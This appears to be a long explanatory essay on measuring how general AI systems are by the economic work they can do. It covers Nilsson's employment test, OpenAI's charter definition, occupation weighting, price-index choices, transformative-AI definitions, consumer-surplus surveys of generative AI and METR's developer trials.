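# Measuring how general AI systems are by the economic work they can do

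## What it means to measure generality by economic work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that could do most kinds of work people do, rather than one built for a single purpose. Generality in this sense is the range of work a system can do to an acceptable standard, which is separate from how well it does any one kind. A program that beats every human chess player but can do nothing else is very strong at chess and has almost no generality.

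Under many definitions of AGI, a system counts as general once it can do most of the jobs that people do for pay. Researchers disagree about how close current systems are to that standard, and they cite very different evidence, from tests on professional tasks to wage and employment data.

### Why researchers turned to paid work

AGI has no agreed definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares several families of definition and finds that they measure different quantities. One is based on how well and how widely a system performs, another on how its mental abilities compare with those of a well-educated adult, and a third on how efficiently it learns a skill it has never practised. A system can therefore meet one definition and fail another, and better data about the system will not resolve the disagreement.

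Human ability doesn't provide a ready-made scale either. In 2009, a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee to plan a roadmap for their field. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) judged human general intelligence too varied for any comprehensive, fine-grained measure to be practical. They wanted a provisional goal that everyone could accept, and chose one that an earlier researcher had stated in terms of paid work.

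Single feats have a poor record as tests of generality. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the research nonprofit MIRI, gives several examples. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, and as late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good took grandmaster chess as a sign that machine "ultra-intelligence" was close. Computers overtook the best human players in the late 1990s but still could do little else. Later proposed tests, such as having a robot make coffee in an unfamiliar house or earn a university degree, are harder, but each still tests a system in only one setting.

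Exams written for people raise a different problem. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that their designers assume that candidates have the basic features of human intelligence. Someone who passes a bar exam can almost certainly also remember last week's meeting and notice that a client is upset, so examiners don't test for these abilities. We can't assume the same of a machine that passes. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman, also writing for the OECD, calls human ability testing fundamentally mismatched with the question of whether AI can replace workers. Judging the work itself avoids part of this problem, since an employer can evaluate a finished audit without any theory of the mind that produced it.

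### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, made the best-known proposal of this kind in a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. In the passage that the Foresight Institute reproduces, Nilsson also proposed measuring progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably.

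Nilsson chose a sample of 22 jobs from a list of more than 1,500, and he showed it again beside the Turing test in his 2008 lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. The sample includes paralegals, programmers and financial examiners, as well as dishwashers, home health aides and roofers' helpers. About nine of the 22 jobs are mainly physical. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and he answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, given that "humans do all of those things."

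Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs. Later in the article, as MIRI notes, he required only that we be able to automate them, whether or not anyone has done so. This was partly because he thought many present jobs would probably disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

In the abstract, which Adams and colleagues quote in full, Nilsson also argued for reaching the goal with general-purpose, "educable" systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs humans can perform, rather than with special-purpose ones. Later users of the test often drop this condition. Without it, a thousand separate programs that each do one job would score as high as one system that had learned all thousand. MIRI describes a "Kludge AI" of roughly the first sort, a bundle of the best narrow programs, and says it would not have general intelligence because it might not be able to apply what it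 learned in one field to another. A high score on the employment test is therefore evidence of generality only when a single system achieved it, and the evidence is stronger the less job-specific preparation that system received.

MIRI also suggested running the test by drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. Probably no single human could pass such exams for a long list of jobs. The full employment test compares a machine with a whole workforce, which is a much harder standard to meet than that of a typical adult.

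### OpenAI's charter and what it leaves open

The most widely quoted economic definition is in OpenAI's April 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This is a higher standard of quality than Nilsson's, which only requires systems to do the job acceptably. The idea of tying AGI to useful work is older than the charter. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, traces it to a 1997 paper on international security. That paper described systems usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence.

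OpenAI's wording has varied. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a phrase that doesn't mention work. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that new principles the company published that year put less weight on AGI than the charter did. The 2018 definition is still used, but anyone who wants to apply it has to specify several things it leaves open.

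OpenAI's charter does not list which occupations count, and "most" could mean most occupations, most working hours or most of what employers pay in wages. The charter also does not set a date for valuing the work. The value of work depends on the surrounding economy, and a task that machines have made cheap no longer counts for much, so whether a system meets the definition can depend on which year's prices are used.

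Defining generality as outperforming humans at economically valuable work also leaves out cost. AI Impacts' *Human-level AI* (2014) separates human-level AI at any cost from human-level AI at human cost, and holds that the second is more relevant to questions such as job displacement. Suppose a system did a paralegal's week of work better than the paralegal, but used $50,000 of computing. It would meet the definition for that work, but no law firm would want it. Some definitions do include cost. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys that ask about unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

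Definitions also differ on whether physical work counts. Nilsson clearly included it. METR excludes it, and uses AGI to mean AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last months. A system that wrote excellent legal briefs but could not lift a patient out of bed might meet METR's definition and not Nilsson's. It is unclear from the charter's wording which definition is the right comparison.

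METR lists two other economic definitions that leave out work: $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world output. Neither measures breadth. A company could earn $100 billion from a system that excels at one lucrative activity, and an account of generality must distinguish that system from one that can do a little of everything.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

Applying any of these definitions requires a way to divide up the economy's work. A task is one piece of work, such as checking the citations in a contract. A job is the set of tasks that one person does, and an occupation is a class of similar jobs, such as paralegal.

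For the United States, most researchers divide work into occupations and tasks using O*NET, a public database sponsored by the Department of Labor. O*NET OnLine's *O*NET Overview* lists 923 occupations with full data, covering more than 55,000 kinds of job. Each profile describes an occupation by its tasks, skills, knowledge and abilities. The database links more than 19,000 task statements to over 2,000 detailed work activities, which are grouped into 325 intermediate activities and then 41 general ones. A researcher who has tested an AI on one activity can therefore estimate which other occupations the result might apply to, although the estimate depends on the activity being alike in all of them.

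How general a system appears depends heavily on whether we count tasks or whole jobs. AI systems tend to have a jagged profile, meaning that they are excellent at some work and poor at other work that people find no harder. A system that could do nine tenths of the tasks in every occupation would cover 90% of the economy's work if we counted tasks, but none of it if we counted whole jobs, because each job would still contain something that a person must do.

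This difference seems to affect forecasts, even when forecasters don't notice it. In the surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median expert expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not expect even odds of full automation of labour, which covers whole occupations, until 2116. Progress since then has probably made both dates outdated. Still, the two descriptions are of nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording.

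### The measured share

Nilsson's fraction and the charter's "most" both fit one simple formula:

measured share = Σ (wᵢ × pᵢ)

The sum runs over all occupations. The weight wᵢ is occupation i's share of the economy's work, and the weights add up to 1. The pass mark pᵢ is 1 if the system can do the occupation to the required standard and 0 otherwise. Nilsson's version gives every job the same weight. On one natural reading of the charter, the weights are shares of wages and the system qualifies once the sum exceeds one half.

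An invented economy of 100 workers shows how much depends on the weights.

| Occupation | Workers | Pay of each | Share of occupations | Share of workers | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 20 | $150,000 | 33% | 20% | 53% |
| Home health aide | 50 | $30,000 | 33% | 50% | 26% |
| Retail salesperson | 30 | $40,000 | 33% | 30% | 21% |

If a system passes as a programmer but fails at the other two occupations, it can do 20% of the work by headcount, a third by number of occupations and 53% by wages. By the last measure, it can do most of the economically valuable work with one skill. Wage weights measure value, so a system can score high with very little generality. To judge breadth, readers need the result for each occupation, or at least the number of occupations that contribute to the total.

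Every method of judging AI by economic work supplies the weights, the pass marks or both. Estimates of what an economy would gain or lose with a given system inform the weights. Occupation ratings, tests on professional tasks, workplace trials and trial-hire tests supply pass marks. In a trial-hire test, an employer takes on an AI for a set period and then decides whether to keep it. Labour-market data inform both the weights and the pass marks, because they reflect how many people work in an occupation and whether employers have begun to do without those workers.

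### Ability, profit and use

A pass mark can mean that a system is able to do a job, that having it do the job is profitable, or that firms have actually handed the job over to it. Much confusion about AI and work comes from using evidence for one of these claims in an argument about another.

An employer gains from replacing a worker with a capable AI system only if running the system, checking its output and repairing its mistakes cost less than employing the worker. Even when the switch would be profitable, it may not happen. OnLabor's *Why AI Might Not Take Your Job Just Yet* names regulation and culture as things that can keep people in jobs that technology could do. Layoffs also do not prove that a machine has met the human standard, because a firm may install a system that does the work worse than its staff did if the savings make up for it. Sometimes a job disappears even though no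 machine has learned to do it. Travel websites, for example, let customers book for themselves instead of doing what a travel agent does. Davis makes the general point that a new technology often transforms a whole process, in which case its human-level abilities may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

The newsletter AI Snake Oil uses this distinction to criticize the charter. It argues that outperforming humans at most valuable work is a property of the world, not of an AI system, because it depends on how far people choose to build the system into their institutions. It calls testing a system in a laboratory to see whether it beats people at their jobs "a category error." Its example is the medical researcher, a role that no AI system can fill, however capable, because society will not let AI systems run large experiments on people on their own authority.

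The example does not count against Nilsson's revised test, which measures the capability to automate, because one can still ask what the system could do if the law allowed it. But the test is still open to the other objection, that no one can imitate a real workplace convincingly enough to find out in advance. This seriously limits laboratory tests, and it is why Aguilera Briones finds that economic definitions cannot settle how general present systems are until there is evidence of AI actually substituting for labour. Such evidence comes late, however, and reflects wages, law and habit as well as ability, so laboratory tests are still needed alongside it.

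### Is paid work the right yardstick?

The main objection is that paid work is a limited and changing set of activities, so success at it need not show general ability. The official list of US occupations, for example, covers only work for pay or profit, as BLS's *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* explains, and is meant to reflect the current make-up of the economy. It therefore leaves out raising one's own children and any occupation that does not exist yet.

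Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, develop this into two objections to the charter. First, a definition limited to economically valuable tasks covers only some tasks, so it does not define generality. Second, it is impossible to assess, because testers would have to measure performance on a set of tasks that keeps growing. In practice, fixing the list of jobs at one date answers the second objection but worsens the first, because a developer can more easily train for exactly that list. Goldfeder and colleagues would judge systems by how quickly they adapt to new tasks. They still use value as a criterion, since they propose aiming for the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do.

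The defence of the yardstick is that it measures the consequence society cares about. Incomes and the distribution of power depend on which paid work machines can take over, however one defines intelligence. Even AI Snake Oil, for all its criticism, calls the charter definition "potentially very useful" to people interested in the impact of AI, because a system that met it would unquestionably matter. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) starts from Nilsson's claim about paid tasks for the same reason. He also warns of a "Turing Trap", the temptation to build machines that replace people when machines that extend what people can do might bring greater benefits.

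This defence shows that the measured share is worth knowing, but not that it measures generality. Failure is more informative about generality than success. A system that cannot do most of the jobs on Nilsson's list lacks a breadth that the human workforce has. A system that can do them might be general, or its makers might have prepared it for each one. Giving it paid work that they did not foresee is the way to find out.

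## Valuing a capability in the economy of another date

The choice of year for the weights matters most for the most important machines. They make so much work cheap that their share of the economy can shrink even as they do more work. Counterfactual valuation instead values a capability by the difference in output or welfare between the economy of a stated date with that capability and the same economy without it. The result still depends on the date, and it can be very large for a machine that does only one thing.

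### The argument about farm machines

More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and far fewer do now. *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (ParrotRobot, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, used this history to criticize the definition of artificial general intelligence in OpenAI's charter. ParrotRobot argued that it would make no sense to say farm machines "can outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because the work they do is nowhere near half of the economy's present value. ParrotRobot preferred to count AI as meeting the definition only if it could still do more than half of the valuable work after the economy had adjusted to it. AI would then earn more than half of GDP (gross domestic product, the value of what an economy produces), and wages would make up far less than half.

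A commenter called robo thought that today's values were more informative. In robo's example, someone in 1800 phones someone in 2025 and tries to learn how important mechanized farming and top hats will be by asking what share of the economy each makes up. Both shares are tiny, so the caller wrongly concludes that neither will be important.

robo was especially worried about a world in which AI does remote work for almost nothing but human hands are still valuable. Most spending on work would then go to manual jobs. By ParrotRobot's measure, AI would do only a small share of the economy's work, although it had taken over every job that people can do at a computer. ParrotRobot accepted this result. People in that world would see that AI could not do most of what they did all day, so they would not say that they had AGI. ParrotRobot also objected to robo's measure. Ordinary software, improving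 gradually over 50 years, might automate half of today's tasks without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived.

Both sides have a point, because today's values measure how much a technology would change the present economy, while adjusted values measure how much work would be left for people. The objection about gradual software applies to any count of automated tasks. Choosing a different year only partly answers it, and Nilsson's condition that a single educable system should do the work answers it better.

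The proposed income test is also hard to apply. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviewed economic models of full automation and found that automating all production would lower labour's share of income. But a low labour share would not show that AI was earning the rest, since owners of land, buildings and older machines also receive income.

The computer scientist Julian Togelius had made a stronger version of the farming argument a year earlier, in *On the "economic definition" of AGI* (Togelius, 2024). Once machines do some kind of work, he argued, it loses much of its value and people find new things to do. A thousand years ago, nobody could have foreseen financial controllers or rheumatologists. He therefore called it "preposterous" to claim that any technology would be better than people at the work they invent in response to it.

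This argument is convincing for a farm machine, which cannot do accounting when workers move into that field. It is much weaker for a system that can learn new jobs as readily as people do. The main dispute about generality is whether AI can become such a system, and the history of farm machinery does not settle it. That history does suggest one advantage of ParrotRobot's measure, since a narrow machine's score tends to fall as people move on to other work.

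Togelius also imagines taking a language model to the distant past, along with a computer and a big battery. The model could give advice, but it could not milk cows or harvest wheat, and a farming society can support only a few advisers. Its counterfactual value would be close to zero, even though it would have the same abilities as today.

### Old prices and new prices

Statisticians face the same problem when they measure economic growth. To separate changes in quantities from changes in prices, they value the output of different years at one set of prices. A Laspeyres index uses the earlier year's prices, and a Paasche index uses the later year's:

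Laspeyres = Σ p₀q₁ / Σ p₀q₀

Paasche = Σ p₁q₁ / Σ p₁q₀

Here p is the price of a good and q is its quantity, 0 marks the earlier year and 1 the later one, and each sum runs over all goods.

John Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) gives the example of an economy that makes 3 units of apples and 3 of brass, each priced at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and brass output rises to 15 units while apple output stays the same. Total output triples when valued at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but rises 36% when valued at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50.

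Real economies show differences of this size too. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that US growth in 1998 was 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. The goods whose output grows fastest tend to be those that become cheaper, so older prices give them more weight and raise measured growth. Computers were the most extreme example.

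In these terms, robo wants Laspeyres weights and ParrotRobot wants Paasche weights. Using old prices has a serious weakness. The extra computers of 1998 would have been enormously valuable in 1992, but Whelan points out that the increase would never have happened if prices had not fallen, which makes the comparison "a little odd." The economist Philip Trammell gives a more extreme case. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at the previous year's prices would be astronomical. But Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, says the result would just be a strange world with free orange juice, and its economy would not have exploded in any meaningful sense.

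Base-year weights work reasonably well for measuring the share of the work done in the base year that a system could do, because people chose that amount of work at that year's prices, but they work badly for valuing a large amount of extra output that nobody would have bought at the old price.

Since 1996, the US government has avoided choosing a single year for its growth figures. It takes the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes for each pair of neighbouring periods, which economists call a Fisher index, and chains the results. For apples and brass, the Fisher index is √(3 × 1.36), or about 2. But Whelan shows that chained figures for the parts of an economy do not add up to the chained total, so one cannot simply divide a part's figure by the total to get its share. Researchers measuring the share of the economy's work that AI can do still have to choose a date. Tom Davidson's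 *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, for example, weights cognitive tasks by their economic value in 2022.

### Why spending moves to whatever stays scarce

As farming became cheaper, its share of the economy fell because people can only eat so much, and they spent most of the savings on other things. If they had bought vastly more food instead, they might have gone on spending as much on it as before, and farming's share might not have fallen.

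The economist William Baumol described the general pattern in the 1960s. Some industries become much more productive while others hardly change. A live performance of a string quartet, for example, still needs four players for the whole length of the piece. If people want both kinds of output and cannot easily replace one with the other, a growing share of spending goes to the industries that have hardly changed.

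Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a standard formula that includes this effect. Each task i begins with a share ωᵢ of spending. If the cost of a task changes from 1 to cᵢ, its new share is:

sᵢ = ωᵢcᵢ^(1−σ) / Σ ωⱼcⱼ^(1−σ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily the economy replaces one task with another when their relative costs change. If σ is 1, spending shares stay the same. If it is above 1, spending moves towards the tasks that have become cheaper, and if it is below 1, spending moves away from them, as Baumol described. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, though they note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

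Their most extreme scenario resembles robo's world, where remote work is cheap and physical work is valuable. By 2030, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work but has no direct effect on physical tasks. Wages end up 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations and 34% higher in all others than they would have been without AI. The scenario shows how success at one kind of work can raise the price of another, though it is not a forecast.

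### One machine with three scores

A hypothetical economy shows how much the measures can differ. Its 100 workers together produce one bundle of output a year, with 60 farming and 40 providing services. Every bundle needs food and services in the same fixed proportion. Someone then invents a machine that cuts the labour needed for farming by 95%. Producing the food for one bundle now takes the equivalent of 3 workers instead of 60, including the labour needed to build and run the machine.

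A whole bundle now takes the labor of 43 workers, 3 for food and 40 for services. The 100 workers can make 100/43, or about 2.33, bundles. About 7 of them work on farm machines and 93 work in services.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the work at old weights | 60/100 | 60% |
| Share of the cost at new weights | 3/43 | 7% |
| Output lost if the machine is removed | 1 − 43/100 | 57% |

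Each score is useful for a different decision. Someone planning for the machine's arrival needs the 60%, because that is the share of workers whose jobs it will affect. An engineer considering improvements to the machine needs the 7%, because another 10% off the cost of farm work would now reduce the cost of a bundle by only 0.7%. The same improvement would have saved 6% before the machine existed. ParrotRobot mentions the general rule, known as Domar aggregation, that a sector's productivity growth adds to the economy's growth in proportion to the sector's revenue. The 57%, which is the counterfactual value, matters to anyone who might lose the machine.

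The 57% is farming's old share multiplied by the saving, or 0.60 × 0.95. It is close to the old-weight score only because the machine is so cheap. A machine that halved the cost of farm work would still do 60% of the work at old weights, but removing it would reduce output by only 30%.

The 57% figure also depends on workers having time to return to the fields. If the machine vanished overnight, the 7 people who had worked on it could grow food for only 0.12 bundles by hand. Output would be 95% lower until others joined them. Any estimate of what people would lose without AI, including one based on surveys or prices, therefore has to specify how much time they have to adjust.

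Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, equivalent to setting σ to 0. The next table uses the formula from Korinek and colleagues to show the results for the same machine when food and services can replace each other more easily.

| Elasticity σ | Farming's share at new weights | Bundles of output | Output lost if the machine is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 2.33 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.50 | 71% |
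| 1 | 60% | 6.03 | 83% |
| 2 | 97% | 12.40 | 92% |

The machine is the same in every row. Its share at new weights ranges from 7% to 97% because buyers respond differently to cheap food in each row.

None of these scores measures how many kinds of work the machine can do. The farm machine does only one. Suppose the 60 workers had instead been programmers, accountants, translators and everyone else who can work remotely, while the other 40 did manual jobs. With fixed proportions, an AI system that cut the cost of all remote work by 95% would also score 60%, 7% and 57%, even though it had taken over hundreds of occupations. Neither a high value nor a small share of the adjusted economy is therefore enough to establish how broad a system is. As with wage weights, distinguishing the two systems requires a list of the jobs each can do.

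### Definitions by effect on the whole economy

Some researchers define advanced AI by how much it changes the economy or society instead of by a list of jobs. Holden Karnofsky, who led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the time, introduced an influential definition of this kind in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution."

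He also gave a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that drives such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of wages worldwide.
- It can drive the transition directly, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

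The route through jobs and wages uses base-year weights, since Karnofsky fixed the date at 2016.

Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, possibly because it sounds like talk of a "4th industrial revolution". In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) responded to loose use of the term by separating levels of change. They reserve "radically transformative" for change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

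Other definitions set a growth rate. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, "assuming that it is used everywhere that it would be economically profitable". METR traces the lower threshold of 10% growth in world output to remarks by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in February 2025. Some economic modellers call rates of 30% a year or more "explosive growth".

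In September 2022, the Future Fund, a short-lived philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, defined AGI for a prize competition about AI forecasts. It described a world in which, for any job that any human can do, some computer program, not necessarily the same one each time, can do the same job for $25 an hour or less. AGI would exist once AI systems "power a comparably profound transformation (in economic terms or otherwise)" to the one such a world would bring.

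After the fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy ran a successor competition in 2023 that again defined AGI by the tasks it can do. It defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at roughly human cost or less.

### A narrow system and a slowly adopted one

Two imaginary systems show what these definitions measure. One is extremely valuable but does only one kind of work. The other could do nearly every job as well and as cheaply as people, but law and habit keep most employers from using it for decades.

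| Definition | Narrow but very valuable | Broad but slowly adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: change on the scale of the industrial revolution | Can pass | Fails until enough people use it |
| Karnofsky: most jobs or wages of 2016 | Fails, unless its field makes up over half of either | Passes |
| Cotra: tenfold growth if used wherever profitable | Passes if it speeds up growth enough | Probably passes |
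| World growth of 10% | Passes if it raises output fast enough | Fails |
| Future Fund: comparably profound transformation | Can pass | Fails until enough people use it |
| Open Philanthropy (2023): nearly all valuable tasks | Fails | Passes |

Karnofsky deliberately defined transformative AI to include systems whose impact comes from a few domains, such as one that speeds up important areas of science but is limited elsewhere. Evidence that AI is transformative in his sense is therefore not evidence that it is general. The Future Fund more confusingly calls a similar idea AGI. It explains in its announcement that AI that automated scientific and technological progress would probably count as AGI, even if it could not replace people in every job.

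Whether a capability meets a growth threshold depends heavily on how fast people adopt it. The farm machine raises output once, by 133%. If farmers take 50 years to adopt it, it adds about 1.7% a year to growth. If they take three years, it adds about 32% a year, enough to count as explosive growth. The total gain is the same in both cases, and growth returns to its earlier rate once everyone has adopted the machine.

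Cotra's clause about profitable use sets aside delays caused by law or habit, but it makes no allowance for a system that is too expensive. Kokotajlo describes a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought and therefore has little economic effect until it becomes cheaper or more capable. Forecasters seem to expect AI capability to grow without a matching economic impact. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, noted that forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus combined rapid progress in AI with fairly flat economic variables.

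Even rapid adoption would not guarantee rapid measured growth. In Trammell's model, people get only a limited benefit from any one good, but new goods keep becoming available. Every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but by then people have moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Output of one good after another grows explosively, yet the growth rate of real GDP never changes. If AI automates everything, Trammell's estimates imply about a one in four chance that growth never exceeds ten times its present rate, so a fully general system could miss Cotra's threshold.

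A growth threshold can also overstate how general AI systems are. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP growth reaches 15% a year although AI does less than half of today's cognitive work and no manual work. World growth at that rate would pass Nadella's threshold even though the systems could not do most jobs.

Cotra has since proposed a milestone that does not use GDP. In early 2026, her newsletter Planned Obsolescence described a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to run power plants, repair robots, mine quartz and manufacture chips, so no narrow system could pass, though a broad system could still fail if people had kept these jobs. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects the AI industry to automate its own supply chain soon after it can, and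 doubts that regulation or culture would delay this by more than a couple of years.

Her reasoning is specific to that industry, where companies have strong reasons to automate quickly. It gives little evidence about hospitals or schools, and an AI population could sustain itself without being able to teach children or care for patients. The milestone requires much more breadth than a growth rate does, but it covers only the work that machines need to survive, which is part of the work that people pay for.

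## What users would pay, and what losing AI would cost

Researchers cannot observe the same economy both with and without AI, so they estimate AI's counterfactual value from small experiments and market data. The most direct method is to offer people money to stop using AI for a while.

### Paying people to give up AI

Consumer surplus is the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Users of a free chatbot pay nothing, so all the value they get is consumer surplus, and none of it appears in sales data. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis explored a way to measure consumer surplus from free digital goods. They later applied the same method to generative AI, tools such as ChatGPT that produce text and images.

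Researchers offer each participant one amount of money, drawn at random from a fixed list, to give up the product for a month. Someone who refuses $20 values the month at more than $20. Because different people get different offers, the researchers can plot a demand curve, which shows the share of people who would keep the product at each price. The area under the curve is the average value per user, because each extra dollar of price adds to the average only for the people who would still refuse.

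Slides by the economist Avinash Collis give the share of users who would keep AI at each offer, which is the basis of the first estimate for generative AI. The last column shows each gap between offers multiplied by the average share who would keep AI across that gap, assuming that everyone would refuse $0.

| Offer for one month | Share who would keep AI | Area added since the previous offer |
|---|---|---|
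| $1 | 55.9% | $0.78 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.07 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.94 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $5.76 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.34 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.55 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $49.63 |

The areas add up to about $98 a month, the mean Collis uses. He multiplied it by 82.3 million American users and 12 months to get $97 billion for 2024. Half of the $98 comes from the gap between the offers of $150 and $400, so the mean would have been about $48 if the offers had stopped at $150. 44% of users would have given up AI for a dollar.

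Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, give the method in full. They recruited American adults through the survey platform Prolific, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, and screened out anyone who had never used generative AI. After removing poor-quality responses they had 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They offered each person one of seven amounts from $1 to $500 to give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning. They then fitted a smooth curve to the answers:

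share keeping AI at offer p = 1 / (1 + (p/m)^β)

Here m is the median value, the offer that half of users would accept, and β measures how quickly acceptance rises as the offer increases. The mean is the area under this curve up to $500.

Between the two surveys, the mean rose from $98 to $124.50 and the median from $3.39 to $11.48, although the paper elsewhere puts the 2025 median at $2.27. The number of users grew from about 99 million to 115 million. Together these changes raised the estimated surplus from $116 billion to $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the latest figure, $183 billion for July 2026, or about 0.6% of US GDP. Value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the growth over those months came from new users.

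The survey offers were hypothetical. In an earlier experiment on Facebook, some participants actually had to give up the service, as the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) explains. Slides by Brynjolfsson (2025) report that experiments with real stakes often produce higher valuations, so the hypothetical format does not necessarily inflate the total. The $500 limit probably lowers it, since 12% of respondents refused that much. People usually want more money to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, so the $183 billion does not measure what AI companies could collect by charging everyone. Only about a quarter of the March respondents had a paid subscription, including those whose employers paid.

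The total has a more basic problem as an estimate of what the country would lose without AI, because each respondent imagines giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. An office worker could ask a colleague to run a query, which would be impossible if the whole office had lost access. A job applicant who uses AI only because rivals do might lose nothing if every applicant stopped. The first effect makes the total too low, the second makes it too high, and nobody knows which is larger. The total also leaves out most of what employers gain, because a worker deciding whether to accept $100 to give up AI has little reason to count the firm's profits.

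### Workers who would not do without it

METR accidentally came across a version of this choice with real stakes. In early 2025 it ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. It began a second trial that August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

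In February, METR (2026) reported that the new data were unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part. They did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI.

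The trial was therefore missing many of the people and tasks that AI was most likely to help. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% among the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and by an estimated 4% among the new ones, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks both results probably understate the true benefit.

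The refusals are good evidence that some programmers value AI at more than the pay METR offered. They don't provide a demand curve, because METR did not vary the pay at random. METR also paid a lower rate than in the first trial, which may explain part of the rise in refusals.

They are weaker evidence about productivity. Fortune reported that developers in the first trial had expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down. A programmer might also prefer AI because it makes the work less tiring, which is a real benefit but doesn't increase output. The Next Web also raises the possibility that AI-written code ships quickly but causes bugs later. If so, a developer could sincerely refuse to work without a tool that was costing the employer money. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, though its data are only very weak evidence of how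 much.

Losing AI is also different from never having had it. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* describes an AI assistant that suggested answers to customer-support workers. When it went down, workers who had been using it still outperformed those who never had, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. The drop in performance during an outage would therefore understate the assistant's contribution, though it could overstate the contribution for programmers who have fallen out of practice at writing code by hand.

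### Cheaper and more useful

Market prices are easier to collect than survey answers, but they can move in the opposite direction from usefulness. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes research by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, which tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do it for 0.04 cents.

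Prices fall fastest when a capability is new, by about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors reach it.

A hypothetical translation market shows how this affects measured value. Suppose clients pay $1.30 per document to translate a million documents, which are worth $3 each to them on average. The price then falls 13-fold to 10 cents, and clients also translate 3 million less important documents, worth 60 cents each on average.

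| | At $1.30 | At 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Documents translated | 1 million | 4 million |
| Total value to clients | $3.0 million | $4.8 million |
| Spending | $1.3 million | $0.4 million |
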